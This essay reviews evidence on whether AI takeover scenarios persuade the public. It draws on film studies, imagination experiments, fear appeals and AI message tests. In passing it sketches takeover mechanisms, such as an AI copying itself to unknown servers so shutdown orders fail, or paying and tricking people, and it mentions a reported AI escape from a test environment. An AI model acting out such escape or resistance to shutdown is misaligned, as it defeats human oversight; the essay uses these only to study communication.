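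Leiserowitz concludes that a film can have social impact "at scale. Period." About 10% of Americans saw the film. If it caused the entire 11-point gap in concern, it raised national concern by about 1.1 points. That is still a lot of people, but the change would be hard to detect in a national poll.

In the British study, *Does tomorrow ever come?* (2006), Lowe, Brown and colleagues questioned people who had just bought a ticket at a Norwich cinema, then questioned them again after the film. This avoided comparing viewers with non-viewers. They got 301 complete questionnaires. Only 5% of respondents had come because they were interested in climate or environmental films, while 74% had liked the trailer. If American viewers were similar, Leiserowitz's comparison may be less biased than it looks.

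Average concern about climate change rose from 4.20 to 4.39 on a scale from 1 to 5. Based on the distribution of changes, about 26% of viewers became more concerned, 12% became less concerned and 61% gave the same answer. The average rise was about 5% of the scale's range, close to what Scott Alexander's readers reported after a long essay on AI risk. Concern about radioactive waste and biodiversity also rose, but concern about terrorism, AIDS and poverty didn't change significantly, so viewers weren't simply giving gloomier answers to every question.

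Lowe and colleagues also found that, after seeing the film, viewers thought they were less likely to experience climate change in their own lifetime. The rating fell from 5.55 to 5.32 on a scale from 1 to 8 (*p* = 0.01). The paper describes this as a fall in viewers' belief in the likelihood of extreme events, which is its best-known finding, but experiencing climate change is not the same as experiencing an extreme event. Viewers rated the likelihood of the sudden change shown in the film only after watching it (4.34 out of 8), so there is no earlier rating to compare with.

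Viewers became slightly more concerned about climate change but slightly less inclined to expect it in their lifetime. The study had no control group, so some of either change could come from answering the same questions twice. But repetition alone doesn't obviously explain why the two answers moved in opposite directions.

Lowe and colleagues discussed the film with 11 of the viewers a month later, and their comments suggested an explanation. Most didn't believe the events in the film could happen. One asked how you could freeze the world in a day. Another complained that you didn't know "where the truth ended and Hollywood started". The American landmarks made the disaster feel distant to some of the Norwich viewers. Several said their concern had faded as they got on with their lives, although one was recycling more.

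Right after the film, 83% of the 301 viewers correctly identified fresh water flowing into the North Atlantic as the cause of the film's sudden climate change. People can evidently understand and remember a causal mechanism without believing that it would work as shown. Explaining how an AI takeover would happen may therefore not convince people who doubt that it could.

The British and American results may not conflict. Someone can accept that global warming *could* shut down the Gulf Stream and still think it won't happen in their lifetime. If a takeover scenario had both effects, its readers would worry more about AI and agree that a takeover was possible, but expect it later. The scenario would then appear to succeed in a study that asked only about concern and to backfire in one that asked about the next ten years.

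Readers might also confuse one story with the whole risk. Finding a particular takeover scenario absurd gives them little reason to lower their overall estimate, because a takeover could happen in many other ways. But if they know no other scenario, they may lower it anyway. Researchers could check for this by asking people about the scenario and about AI takeover in general, both before and after they read the scenario.

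### Killer robots

In 2018 the political scientists Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter published the best-known experiment on science fiction and AI, a survey of 1,000 Americans about autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without a human decision. As they explain on the website Good Authority, they asked half the participants which popular films and series they had seen, including several with killer robots, before asking about the weapons. The other half got the questions in the opposite order. Participants didn't watch a film as part of the experiment. Young and Carpenter also tested whether calling the weapons "killer robots" changed people's answers.

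Neither the order nor the label had a significant effect overall. An earlier survey by Carpenter also found that the label didn't increase opposition, and Carpenter concluded that people fear the weapons themselves rather than the name "killer robots".

People who had seen a lot of science fiction were more opposed to autonomous weapons, and the most devoted fans were more opposed when the questions about films came first. The survey randomized only the order of the questions. Fans had chosen their own films over many years, so something else about them could explain their opposition. The effect of question order among the most devoted fans is better evidence that films matter, but it comes from a small part of the sample.

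Young and Carpenter found that reminding people of killer robot films they had already seen didn't change their answers. They suggest that such fiction has no significant effect on the general population, but their experiment can't establish this, because a reminder is a much weaker treatment than watching a film. Practically every American adult has also absorbed the idea of a murderous robot, so both halves of the sample had already felt most of whatever effect *The Terminator* has.

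*Exposure to Cinematic Depictions of Robots and Attitudes* found the opposite pattern in a survey at a film event in London. People who had seen more robot films had more positive attitudes towards robots, and *Wall-E* was among the films that seemed to have this effect. The results are preliminary, and people who already like robots may choose to watch more films about them, so the survey is weak evidence that the films changed attitudes.

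Across three experiments, *It's the End of the World and They Know It* (2018) found that dystopian stories made people more willing to justify radical political action, especially violence. The stories didn't reduce people's trust in politics or their sense that they could influence it. These experiments weren't about AI takeover, and thinking that violence can be justified is very different from committing it. Still, studies of AI takeover scenarios should measure support for violence as well as worry, so that people who publish frightening scenarios in the hope of getting AI regulated know whether the scenarios have this effect too.

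### Is the comparison fair?

Trippenbach and colleagues think *The Day After* is a poor guide to how films about AI would affect viewers. They believe the film changed opinion and policy, but argue that history contributed to its success. Atomic bombs had destroyed two cities, and millions of people alive in 1983 had lived through the Second World War. Nobody has lived through an AI takeover, and films that depict one may lead audiences to group it with superhero villains.

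Nuclear war has a precedent in Hiroshima, while AI takeover has none. That difference could explain why a film about nuclear war persuaded viewers, but researchers mostly didn't find that it did. The studies in Fiske's review found no change in views on nuclear policy. If a film about a danger with a precedent couldn't change those views, a takeover story might do even worse. This supports Trippenbach and colleagues' doubts about extinction messages better than their own account of the film does.

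It is also unclear how much the precedent of Hiroshima and Nagasaki helped. When Fiske and other researchers asked Americans to describe a nuclear war, the answers contained about twice as much abstract as concrete content, despite the pictures from Hiroshima. People in one local survey put the chance of nuclear war in their lifetime at one in three, yet Americans generally reported worrying about it very little. *Hiroshima-Nagasaki: 1945*, a documentary studied in 1970, affected viewers much as *The Day After* did. They became more anxious and less eager to survive a nuclear war, but their policy views stayed the same. The comparison is rough because the films came out more than a decade apart, but real events don't appear to have affected viewers much more than invented ones.

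*The Day After Tomorrow* is probably the closer match for AI takeover. Climate change was already under way in 2004, and people in Norwich connected it with weather they had experienced. But they didn't believe the world could freeze in a day, which no one had seen happen. Similarly, many people have used a chatbot that misbehaved, but no one has seen an AI system take over a country. Familiarity with a mild form of a danger may not make the extreme form more believable.

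A takeover scenario may also be more persuasive than *The Day After*. By 1983, about 70% of Americans already rated their chances of surviving a nuclear war as poor, and people didn't need a film to explain how a bomb could kill them. Someone who can't imagine how a computer program could kill anyone has much more to learn from a scenario.

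## When does a scenario seem far-fetched, and does it then backfire?

Readers may find a takeover scenario ridiculous. People who advise against such scenarios often say that far-fetched ones "backfire", a word that covers several reactions, some much less serious than others. Nobody appears to have shown that reading a takeover scenario makes people less convinced of the danger.

### Disbelief, distrust and backlash

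The mildest reaction is to disbelieve the story and keep the same view of AI, in which case the scenario fails to persuade but doesn't backfire. For example, a woman who thinks there is a 5% chance of an AI catastrophe might read that drones will hunt down the survivors, decide that this is silly, and still think the chance is 5%.

A scenario that seems far-fetched does some damage if the reader also decides that its author is a crank. Her estimate of the risk may stay at 5%, but she may ignore the author's next warning, even a sober one about testing rules. Researchers could measure this by giving everyone a second, milder message from the same author and checking whether people who had read the scenario trusted it less. People can also react this way without reading a scenario. When Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* asked people about a one-sentence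 warning with no story in it, one replied, "I think these people watch a little too many sci fi movies".

Backlash means that readers end up less convinced, less worried or less supportive of regulation than similar people who never saw the message. Only a control group can show this. Suppose the average estimate falls from 20% to 18% among a scenario's readers, and from 20% to 16% among people in the same survey who read about gardening. The scenario then raised estimates by two points relative to the control group, even though its readers' estimates fell. Estimates also fell when AI Impacts listed counterarguments, and cinema-goers in Norwich left *The Day After Tomorrow* thinking they were less likely to experience climate change, but neither result was compared with a control group.

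### Imagining an event, or failing to

Asking people to imagine an event can make them think it more likely. *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event* (Carroll, 1978) reports two experiments on this. Before the 1976 US presidential election, 97 undergraduates were asked to imagine either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning. Those who imagined Carter winning thought he was more likely to win than those who imagined Ford winning did. In the second experiment, 93 students imagined a good or a bad season for the college football team that had won the last championship. Those who imagined a good season were more likely to predict that the team would play in a major bowl game, but imagining made no difference to their predictions of its season record.

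Carroll's explanation is the availability heuristic, the habit of judging how likely something is by how easily it comes to mind. Someone who has just pictured a Carter victory can easily picture it again, and mistakes that ease for a sign that Carter will win.

Some of the students also had to explain the event they had imagined, but their predictions were no different from those of students who had only imagined it. A causal mechanism may still help persuade people. If about half of the 97 students gave explanations, the election experiment could reliably detect only a difference of about 0.57 SD between the two halves, so it could easily have missed a useful effect. The students also knew how a candidate wins an election, whereas someone who has no idea how a computer program could hurt anyone may be unable to picture a takeover until somebody explains the steps.

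Gregory, Cialdini and Carpenter found in 1982 that imagining an event can affect behaviour as well as beliefs. People who imagined winning a contest or being arrested for a crime came to think that event more likely to happen to them. The researchers also asked some homeowners to imagine enjoying cable television and told others about its benefits. About 47% of those who imagined it later subscribed, compared with about 20% of those who were only told.

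All of these events are easy to picture. In *Imagining Can Heighten or Lower the Perceived Likelihood of Contracting a Disease* (2012, first published in 1985), Sherman, Cialdini and colleagues also tested one that is hard to picture. They told students about an invented disease, Hyposcenia-B, that was supposedly spreading on campus. Some students read about familiar symptoms, such as headaches and muscle aches, and others about symptoms that are hard to picture, such as an inflamed liver and a malfunctioning nervous system. Compared with only reading about the symptoms, imagining the familiar ones made students think they were more likely to catch the disease, while trying to imagine the unfamiliar ones made them think they were less likely to. They had apparently taken the difficulty of picturing the disease as a sign that they wouldn't get it.

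Although most readers can picture empty supermarket shelves, few can picture an AI system copying itself to rented servers or designing proteins that assemble into artificial life. These parts of a typical takeover scenario are as hard to picture as an inflamed liver. If the 1985 result applies to them, readers who try to picture one and fail will think a takeover less likely than if they hadn't tried.

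However, the students had to imagine the illness themselves from a list of symptoms, whereas a scenario can describe the takeover for the reader. A doubter who asks how AI could kill everyone has presumably already tried to imagine it and failed. If that failure makes a takeover seem less likely, it did so before the doubter opened the scenario, and a well-written scenario might reverse the effect. An abstract argument would then be riskier, because it says that a superhuman AI would find some way to defeat humanity but leaves the reader to work out how. No experiment has tested this, but it is at least as reasonable a reading of the 1985 result as the idea that detail backfires.

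The evidence from later studies is mixed. In one, researchers reused Hyposcenia-B and added a real disease, AIDS. As before, imagining the symptoms changed how vulnerable students felt to the invented disease. For AIDS, the researchers found no significant effect of how easy the symptoms were to imagine. Women felt more vulnerable to AIDS after reading about the symptoms, and men after imagining them. Difficulty imagining a danger may therefore matter most when people know nothing else about it. Few people in late 2026 know nothing about rogue AI, so failing to picture a takeover may affect people's judgment less now than it would have ten years ago.

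Advertising researchers have found a similar reversal. Petrova and Cialdini reported in 2005 that inviting people to imagine using a product could make them less likely to choose it if they had a weak visual imagination or if the advertisement wasn't vivid. That experiment measured what people wanted, not what they expected to happen. There seems to be no large, preregistered replication of the disease experiment. Its result calls for caution because many findings from small psychology experiments of that period have shrunk or disappeared when researchers repeated them.

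Experience of something similar can also help people imagine a new danger. During the COVID pandemic, people who had recently been in hospital for another reason, or whose relatives had, were more pessimistic about COVID, though not necessarily more accurate. Older people were much less pessimistic than younger people about how deadly COVID was, even when estimating the danger to themselves, which was in fact greater. The researchers suggest that older people could remember surviving many other kinds of adversity, which made death from COVID harder to imagine.

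### Which doubts could a mechanism answer?

A scenario can help persuade only people whose doubts are about how a takeover would happen. In 2023, the Center for AI Safety published a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside other risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. Rethink Priorities asked 1,101 Americans whether they agreed with it, and why. David Moss and Lance Bush sorted the answers of the 342 people who disagreed, and one answer could count under several headings. The last column of this table is a judgement about scenarios and was not part of the survey.

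| Reason for disagreeing | Share of the 342 | Could a mechanism answer it? |
|---|---|---|
| Other priorities matter more | 36.0% | Probably not |
| AI won't cause extinction | 23.4% | Sometimes |
| AI isn't a threat yet | 21.6% | Partly |
| Humans will stay in control | 8.8% | Yes |
| AI has benefits | 8.8% | No |
| AI isn't capable of causing harm | 5.0% | Yes |
| The fear comes from science fiction | 2.9% | Sometimes |
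| AI has no physical body | 0.6% | Yes |

The three reasons marked "yes" add up to 14.4%, or at most 49 people, which is about 4% of everyone surveyed. If a mechanism could also persuade everyone who said AI won't cause extinction, the total would rise to about 12% of everyone surveyed. That is still a useful number of people, but the group a scenario might persuade is much smaller than the total number of sceptics.

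The people in that audience asked reasonable questions. One admitted to not understanding AI well and wondered why a dangerous computer "cannot just be shut off". The 91-word scenario in the first section would probably annoy this person, because it doesn't explain why the officials' orders "have no effect". A better version would state that the system is already running on servers the officials don't know about, and that the power stations and ports now depend on it. Another respondent didn't see how an AI without a body could wipe people out. A scenario could answer that by having the AI pay people to do things for it, or trick them into it.

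Some of the 23.4% said that AI would not cause extinction but gave no reason. The survey doesn't show whether they were unable to picture it or had thought about it carefully and rejected it.

The effect on the "not yet" group is harder to judge. Moss was struck by how many people seemed to think that if AI can't cause extinction today, nobody needs to worry about it now. A story that starts with current AI systems and moves forward year by year might help them see why preparation takes time. But a date can also make a story less believable. One respondent had written a research paper in 1984 about how AI would destroy humanity, "and here we are 39 years later". Someone like that may expect *AI 2027* to be wrong too.

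Many people who cited other priorities as their reason for disagreeing were objecting to the comparison in the statement. "It's not nuclear war bad", one wrote. A scenario can avoid that objection by not mentioning nuclear war, but it can't easily persuade someone that AI deserves attention before climate change. Among those who disagreed, 43.3% of younger people and 27.8% of older people cited other priorities. Older people were more likely to say that AI won't cause extinction (28.4% against 19.1%), though that difference was barely significant. If both patterns are real, explaining how AI could cause extinction would be more useful for persuading older sceptics than younger ones. Rethink Priorities calls these age comparisons exploratory.

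The reasons people give may also not be the ones that matter to them. Moss points out that these reasons may be rationalisations, or that someone may have several objections and mention only one. For example, someone who asks why we couldn't just switch off a dangerous AI might hear the answer and then say that climate change is more urgent anyway. Researchers could test this by answering each person's stated objection and asking for their view again, while people in a control group get an answer to an objection they didn't raise.

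The sample was also unweighted and came from Prolific, and people have had three more years of experience with AI since it was collected in 2023. One participant felt safe because Siri couldn't reliably take down a text message, a reason fewer people would give today.

### When science fiction comes true

A real event may make an AI takeover easier to believe than an invented event does. Engagious got this impression from two rounds of dial tests, in which focus groups turn a dial to rate a message moment by moment. The rounds took place on July 28 and 29, 2026, and August 13 and 20, 2026. The groups were made up of conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women.

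In the first round, the script used warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies, as the reason to worry about catastrophic AI. Liberals found this fairly convincing but conservatives didn't. The script included no real incident to back up the warnings, so listeners had to take the executives' word for it, which people who distrust technology companies have little reason to do.

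Between the rounds, details emerged of a real incident in which an AI system left its test environment. Engagious replaced the executives' warnings with a simple account of what had happened. Most participants hadn't heard of it, and many were horrified. Engagious reports a "sizable persuasive effect". Participants no longer treated future catastrophes as implausible scaremongering.

Like a takeover scenario, the account of the incident had a causal mechanism and showed an AI system doing something its makers hadn't intended. But the incident really happened, and it was far less serious than a takeover. The account therefore supports using true stories about small failures more than invented stories about large ones. A scenario could start with a real incident, but Engagious didn't test whether people would accept a story that went from there to human extinction.

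The second script also acknowledged that AI risk sounds like science fiction and Hollywood. Participants responded by mentioning *2001: A Space Odyssey*, *Terminator*, *Maximum Overdrive* and episodes of *Star Trek*. People in these groups still took the danger more seriously, although Trippenbach and colleagues fear that such associations could lead people to dismiss AI takeover. Perhaps recalling a film helps people understand a real event, but when the event is invented, they just think of the film.

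Engagious tested an opposing script with predictions of huge improvements in health, longevity, food production and the economy, and participants didn't believe many of those claims either. People seem to doubt extreme predictions about AI, whether good or bad.

These tests can't establish that the incident changed anyone's mind. Engagious didn't randomly assign people to hear one script or the other, and the second round took place after more news about AI had come out. Besides adding the incident, Engagious added the remarks about Hollywood and replaced a claim that AI makes people dumber with a claim that it is dehumanising, which scored much better. Listeners who liked the earlier part of a script may have been more willing to believe the later part. Engagious published neither the scores nor the number of participants, and focus groups are usually small enough for a few talkative people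 to influence everyone else.

Engagious's summary doesn't say who paid for the research either. That matters because its main conclusion, that there is a compelling case for safety rules, is what a client campaigning for such rules would hope to hear.

Even good dial scores might not last. *UK Compass*, a report on British opinion by Diffusion.Au and CPS Insights, describes dial tests of five policy messages on a scale from 0 to 100. Messages that offered hope without saying who was responsible or what would be done scored well while people were listening but "collapsed on reflection". The messages that scored highest named a specific actor, a tangible consequence and a remedy. None of the messages concerned takeover, but a frightening story could easily have the same problem. This should be fairly simple to check by asking focus group members the same questions a week later.

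### Do dire messages backfire?

Some people expect takeover scenarios to backfire, however plausible they are, because they are about everyone dying. Trippenbach and colleagues predict that most of the public will dismiss a message as stark as "if anyone builds it, everyone dies". They base this partly on terror management theory, which holds that reminders of death make people defend their existing worldview.

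The theory is less secure than they suggest. In *Many Labs 4* (2022), Klein and colleagues describe how 21 laboratories tried to repeat one of its classic experiments, which tested whether people defend their country more strongly against criticism after thinking about their own death. The laboratories found no clear effect among about 2,200 participants, though defenders of the theory dispute the analysis. Even if the effect is real, becoming more protective of your country is very different from deciding that AI is safe.

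Feinberg and Willer's *Apocalypse Soon?* (2011) tested whether dire messages about global warming made people doubt it. In the first experiment, 97 undergraduates read one of two articles. Both began with the same facts about the climate, but one went on to describe the devastation to come and the other described how people could solve the problem. Students who strongly believed that the world is just became more sceptical of global warming after reading the dire version. Feinberg and Willer argue that the suffering of innocent people contradicts the belief in a just world, and that doubting global warming is easier than giving up that belief.

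In the second experiment, 45 people unscrambled sentences that suggested either that the world is just or that it isn't. They then watched alarming videos about global warming. Those who had unscrambled the "just world" sentences were more sceptical afterwards and less willing to reduce their own emissions.

Neither experiment included a group that got no message about the climate, so neither meets the strict test for backlash. In the first, scepticism rose after the article, but only in some of the 97 students. In the second, everyone watched the alarming videos, so the difference between groups came from the sentences. The results also don't show that a dire message fails when it comes with a solution, because the article about solutions left out the devastation. A takeover scenario with a hopeful ending, like one of the two endings of *AI 2027*, includes both the devastation and a solution.

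Larger studies give less reason to worry about backfiring. *Addressing climate change with behavioral science* (Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues, 2024) tested 11 ways of encouraging climate action on 59,440 people in 63 countries. One method, which used alarming information to provoke negative emotions, increased people's willingness to share climate information by about 12%, more than any other. But all the methods had small effects on belief and policy support, mostly among people who weren't already sceptical. None got people to put more effort into a tedious task that paid for real trees, and several reduced that effort. An alarming message may therefore be good at getting people to share it but poor at persuading doubters, which is a less serious problem than backfiring.

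*Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum et al., 2015), which pooled experiments with more than 27,000 people, mostly on health, was even more favourable. Frightening messages moved attitudes, intentions and behaviour in the intended direction by an average of 0.29 SD, and the researchers found no circumstances in which they backfired. However, a reader can do very little alone about an AI takeover, whereas someone frightened of lung cancer can stop smoking.

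The best evidence on AI comes from Hoes and Gilardi. In their study, people who read headlines about extinction rated AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe than a control group did. If the mere mention of extinction made most people defensive, their ratings should have been lower. But the headlines didn't describe how AI would cause extinction, so readers had no particular step to find absurd.

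Other results that people cite against extinction messages don't show backlash either. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* describes a trial by Social Change Lab, a research group, in which 3,467 British adults read about different harms from AI. Extinction scored lowest on willingness to act, at 14 out of 100, while environmental harms scored 100. Extinction also came last in Trippenbach and colleagues' message test. But a message can rank last and still make people more willing to act than no message would. Testing for backlash would require comparing people who read about extinction with people who hadn't read about any harm.

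The same post reports a Seismic Foundation finding that public concern about losing control of AI fell from 67% to 36% in two years, even though warnings had increased. But Trippenbach and colleagues, two of whom work for the foundation, cite its 2025 survey among the polls that show such concern holding steady at around 60%. Both accounts can be right only if they refer to different questions. Even if concern did fall, that wouldn't show that the warnings backfired, because people also got used to chatbots during those two years.

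No study has demonstrated or ruled out true backlash against an AI takeover scenario. None of the studies that gave people a full takeover story had a control group. A future study could also miss backlash if it looked only at the average reader. Suppose a scenario raises concern by 0.2 SD in three quarters of readers and lowers it by 0.2 SD in the rest, perhaps because they find the mechanism absurd. The average would rise by 0.1 SD, so the scenario would seem modestly effective. To have a good chance of detecting the fall, a researcher would need about 390 sceptics in each group, or roughly 1,570 people per group if sceptics were not specially recruited. The researcher would also have to identify the sceptics beforehand, for example by asking whether they think a computer program could ever kill large numbers of people. Sorting readers afterwards by how silly they found the scenario would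 not give a fair comparison, because the control group would not have read it and could not be sorted the same way.

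## Does greater concern about AI become support for regulation or action?

In an experiment with 11,418 people, Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) found that a gloomy message about AI and jobs made people more likely to want the government to step in, but no more willing to sign a petition (*Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*). Nobody appears to have tested whether a takeover scenario gets people to act.

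People who publish scenarios usually hope that readers will come to think an AI takeover is more likely, worry about it, support rules to prevent it, prioritize those rules over other issues, and finally sign a petition or write to a politician. If 100 readers raise their estimate of the likelihood and half of those remaining drop out at each of the four later steps, only about 6 will act. But people can also skip steps. Someone who has never worried about a takeover may want AI companies regulated because of electricity bills, or may sign a petition because a friend asks them to.

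### Worry and the wish for rules

Belief and worry are only loosely connected. Wilson, who ran the pilot study of four short texts, cites a 2023 Rethink Priorities survey in which 22% of US adults thought AI was at least moderately likely to cause extinction within 50 years, but fewer than 10% worried a lot about AI's negative effects in everyday life. Wilson argues that at least 22% should be worrying a lot. But the question was about everyday life, when people rarely think about something that might happen decades from now.

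Perceived risk and support for rules seem to be more closely linked. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 14,239 people in seven countries in December 2025. In a conjoint experiment, respondents chose between invented proposals for regulating AI in the workplace, policing and warfare. The proposals varied at random in whether they put safety or innovation first, gave authority to governments or companies, and worked nationally or internationally.

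Participants chose proposals that put safety first about 56% of the time and those that put innovation first about 44%. These features were randomly assigned to proposals, so this is good evidence that putting safety first makes a proposal more popular. The preference for safety was stronger among people who saw AI as riskier, found its effects on society unpredictable, or expected it to affect them personally.

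The link between perceived risk and support for regulation is only a correlation, because Lundgren and Tallberg randomised the proposals but not how risky people thought AI was. A cautious person may rate AI as risky and also want strict rules for most things, including AI. Or the preference for rules may come first, if someone picks up support for AI regulation from a newspaper and later learns from it to call AI risky. Lundgren and Tallberg write that perceptions of risk "shape" preferences, which goes further than their data. To test this, they would have to randomly assign some people to read something that makes AI seem riskier, then see whether those people choose safety more often. Even then, the result might have little bearing on takeover, since someone who calls AI risky in a survey about policing could be thinking of surveillance cameras.

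Many people already want AI regulated, whatever they think about takeover. Even the less popular features in the conjoint experiment got average ratings above the midpoint of the scale. In the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), a poll of 1,007 likely US voters, respondents preferred mandatory safety and security standards to every alternative they were offered. A takeover scenario can't add much support for measures this popular, but it could add more for stronger ones, such as a pause in development.

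### Telling people it will happen soon

Several experiments have randomly assigned people to receive warnings about AI and work. Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang tested whether hearing that advanced AI will arrive soon makes people want more government action. They surveyed 2,440 US adults in March 2024, according to UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025). Three groups read that experts expected AI to be able to replace workers in many professions, from software engineers to nurses, by a certain year, which was 2026, 2030 or 2060 depending on the group. A control group was given no date.

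According to the study's abstract, which appears in National Affairs' *Real work*, shorter timelines generally didn't increase concern about job loss, and they didn't increase support for a universal basic income, limits on automation or funding for retraining. The university's summary is less consistent, reporting in one place that shorter timelines made people slightly more anxious and in another that only the 2060 date significantly raised worry about job loss. The researchers suggest that people may have found 2060 more believable than a date two years away. If so, a scenario with an early date could fail to persuade some readers who would have accepted the same events set later in the century.

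With about 610 people per group, the experiment could usually detect a difference of 0.16 SD between two dates, so it may have missed a small effect on policy support. But the result fits three earlier experiments by Zhang, in which making people more aware of workplace automation did not increase their support for policies to prepare workers for it (summarised in Berkman Klein Center, *No rage against machines*, 2019).

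Showing people how AI could take their jobs might affect their policy views more than giving them a date such as 2030. Battiston and colleagues describe a 2025 experiment by Anelli and others that showed workers videos of language models performing the most frequent core task in their own occupation. The videos affected support for measures that restrict the technology, such as AI regulation and a tax on automation, but not support for ordinary redistribution. This is mildly encouraging for people who write scenarios with a detailed mechanism, although the videos showed software that already existed.

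Policy views can also change when perceived risk doesn't. In *Rage Against the Machine?*, Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia (2024) studied 1,041 working-age British adults and had some of them use generative AI. Using it didn't make them feel more at risk and gave them a more positive view of the technology, yet they became more supportive of progressive social policy. As with the As-If Machine, changes in people's sense of risk were a poor guide to changes in their policy views.

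### Asking people whether they changed their minds

Wilson asked 100 participants, after they had read one of the four texts, "Has this reading impacted your views on federal regulation of the AI industry?" 80% said they had become more supportive of regulation. (The write-up also gives 81%, but the individual answers add up to 80%.) Wilson asked the question only once, after the reading, and there was no control group.

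To answer accurately, participants had to remember their view of AI regulation from three minutes earlier, compare it with their current view, and judge how much of the difference was due to the text. Many had probably never thought about AI regulation before. Some may have answered a much easier question instead, such as whether AI should be regulated. Someone who has wanted strict rules for years may tick "much more supportive" because it is the strongest way to say so. The wording also suggests that the text was supposed to affect their views.

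Readers who say they are "more supportive" just to express support they already had can inflate the result a lot. If 60 of 100 readers do this and 20 others really change their minds, the survey would show that the text persuaded 80%, four times the true figure.

A better method is to ask the treatment and control groups how strongly they support regulation, without mentioning what they read, and compare the answers. Both groups would include roughly equal numbers of long-standing supporters, so their effect on the comparison would cancel out. Asking the control group whether their text changed their views wouldn't solve the problem, because hardly anyone would say that a text about gardening had changed their views on AI.

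In Wilson's data, the average reported rise in support for regulation was larger than the rise in concern for all four texts. This hints that some people were expressing views they already had, since the pattern would be a bit odd if they had come to support regulation because the text worried them. But the two questions used differently worded scales, so a point on one may not equal a point on the other.

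In reply to a comment on the post, Wilson said there were no current plans for a follow-on study.

### Which message would make people act?

Trippenbach and colleagues tried to find out which messages would get people to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative. They wrote 18 messages, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. On October 20 and 21, 2025, they tested the messages on 1,063 Americans using MaxDiff, a method in which people repeatedly pick the most and least compelling message from a small set.

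Suppose 100 people see the same four messages, and each picks the one most likely to make them act and the one least likely to. A simple score for each message is the number of people who picked it as most likely minus the number who picked it as least likely.

| Message about | Most likely to make me act | Least likely | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs | 40 | 10 | +30 |
| Children | 35 | 15 | +20 |
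| Weapons | 15 | 25 | −10 |
| Extinction | 10 | 50 | −40 |

These scores always add up to zero, so unless all four messages tie, at least one gets a negative score even if every message works. The table could look the same in two different cases. In one, the jobs message on its own would get 12 people in 100 to write to their representative, and the extinction message would get 8. In the other, the jobs message would get 3 to write, and the extinction message would discourage 4 who would otherwise have written. The extinction message would also score better against weaker messages, such as one about AI-written poetry, without anyone becoming more worried about extinction.

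In the real test, each person answered 15 questions with four randomly chosen messages in each, so they saw each message about three times. This produces a more reliable ranking than asking people to rate messages one at a time, because many people give everything a high rating. Jobs came first, children also did very well, and existential risk came last. However, nobody saw a message on its own and there was no control group, so the test measured which messages people preferred, but not whether any message changed their views or led them to act.

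Existential risk was the worst or second-worst theme for most groups in Trippenbach and colleagues' study, but it came fourth out of six among people aged 18 to 24. These results are less uniform than Trippenbach and colleagues say in their abstract, where they write that existential risk did worst "across all demographics".

The low rank of existential risk in this test is also very weak evidence about takeover scenarios, because the messages had almost no room to explain how a takeover would happen. Trippenbach and colleagues kept all the messages to about the same length, and one of the mental health messages, about an AI therapist that made someone doubt reality, was just 14 words long. A message that short can state that AI might kill everyone, but it can't explain how the AI escapes human control, gets resources and stops people from switching it off.

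The weapons of mass destruction theme did better than the existential risk theme, which complicates the advice to avoid talking about catastrophes. A takeover scenario in which an AI system designs a deadly virus belongs to both themes, so the label may affect how people respond. The result also fits poorly with the theory that people reject extinction messages because they don't want to think about death, since weapons of mass destruction also bring death to mind. Death didn't put people off the children's theme either. Focus group participants kept bringing up Sewell Setzer and Adam Raine, two teenagers whose suicides news reports linked to chatbots.

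Focus group participants cared deeply about jobs, the top-ranked theme, but rarely connected the threat to their own job with political action. Many thought it was up to them to retrain. A message can therefore rank first in a test of what would make people act even if the problem it describes doesn't usually lead them to political action.

The test behind the ranking ended when people had picked their messages, so it didn't measure whether the messages led anyone to act. Some readers have treated the ranking as proof that they did. *Messages, frames and messengers*, a proposal for an organisation that would help people talk to the public about AI, says that messages about jobs and children "mobilised best".

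### Should campaigners lead with everyday harms?

Trippenbach and colleagues conclude that campaigners should start with harms people already recognise. They argue that people engage more easily with things they can relate to their own lives, such as a child becoming attached to a chatbot, than with an AI takeover, which nobody has experienced. They also note that Google searches for "AI regulation" stayed close to zero through the major public warnings about extinction, then rose in August 2025, when the press covered suicides linked to chatbots. The timing is suggestive, but someone who searches for the phrase may support regulation, oppose it or be writing an essay about it, and the researchers call this evidence limited.

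Trippenbach and colleagues argue that public anger about chatbots and children could lead to safety tests before release, independent audits, legal liability and protection for whistleblowers. Governments could later use the same rules and institutions against more catastrophic risks. They compare this to environmental policy, where separate worries about air quality, biodiversity and energy security eventually merged into one political agenda. They admit that this might not happen with AI, because politicians could stop at age limits on chatbots.

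That is a serious problem for people who mainly worry about takeover. An age limit doesn't stop an AI system from copying itself to rented servers, and a company can follow every child safety rule while training a system nobody can control. Different fears may lead people to support different measures. In *The Potential for Political Backlash Against AI*, a survey of 6,056 Americans and Canadians, beliefs about who wins and loses from AI predicted support for policies that delay job loss over policies that help workers adapt. This is another correlation, but it makes sense that fears would affect which rules people want, since someone who worries only about jobs has little reason to support a treaty on superintelligence.

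A message about takeover might therefore rank last and still be useful. It could make people aware of a danger they hadn't considered, or raise support for a pause from, say, 30% to 33% when a message about jobs does not. A campaign for safety testing would probably do better to talk about children, but a campaign for a pause may have to explain why a pause is necessary.

The meaning of the low rank also depends on why people put extinction last. Andrea Miotti, who runs the campaign group ControlAI, blames a "massive awareness gap with the public" (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Better explanations could move extinction up if people don't know why anyone fears it, but repeating the explanation won't help if they have heard it and still care more about their jobs. Researchers could test this by explaining the danger to a random half of participants before they do the ranking.

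*A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* argues that people who fear extinction should say so plainly, because listeners can often tell when someone is being "fishy". Its evidence is mostly anecdotal. A friend of the author who had helped draft SB 1047, a Californian AI safety bill, was surprised by how impressive a book's endorsements were and took them as a sign that more people now found the subject respectable. But endorsements from a few prominent people don't show how ordinary voters react. The post also concedes that the author and this friend had each seen earlier evidence as support for what they already believed. An experiment could settle part of this disagreement by having everyone hear a speech about jobs, telling half of them afterwards that the speaker's main fear was extinction, and asking all of them how much they trusted the speaker.

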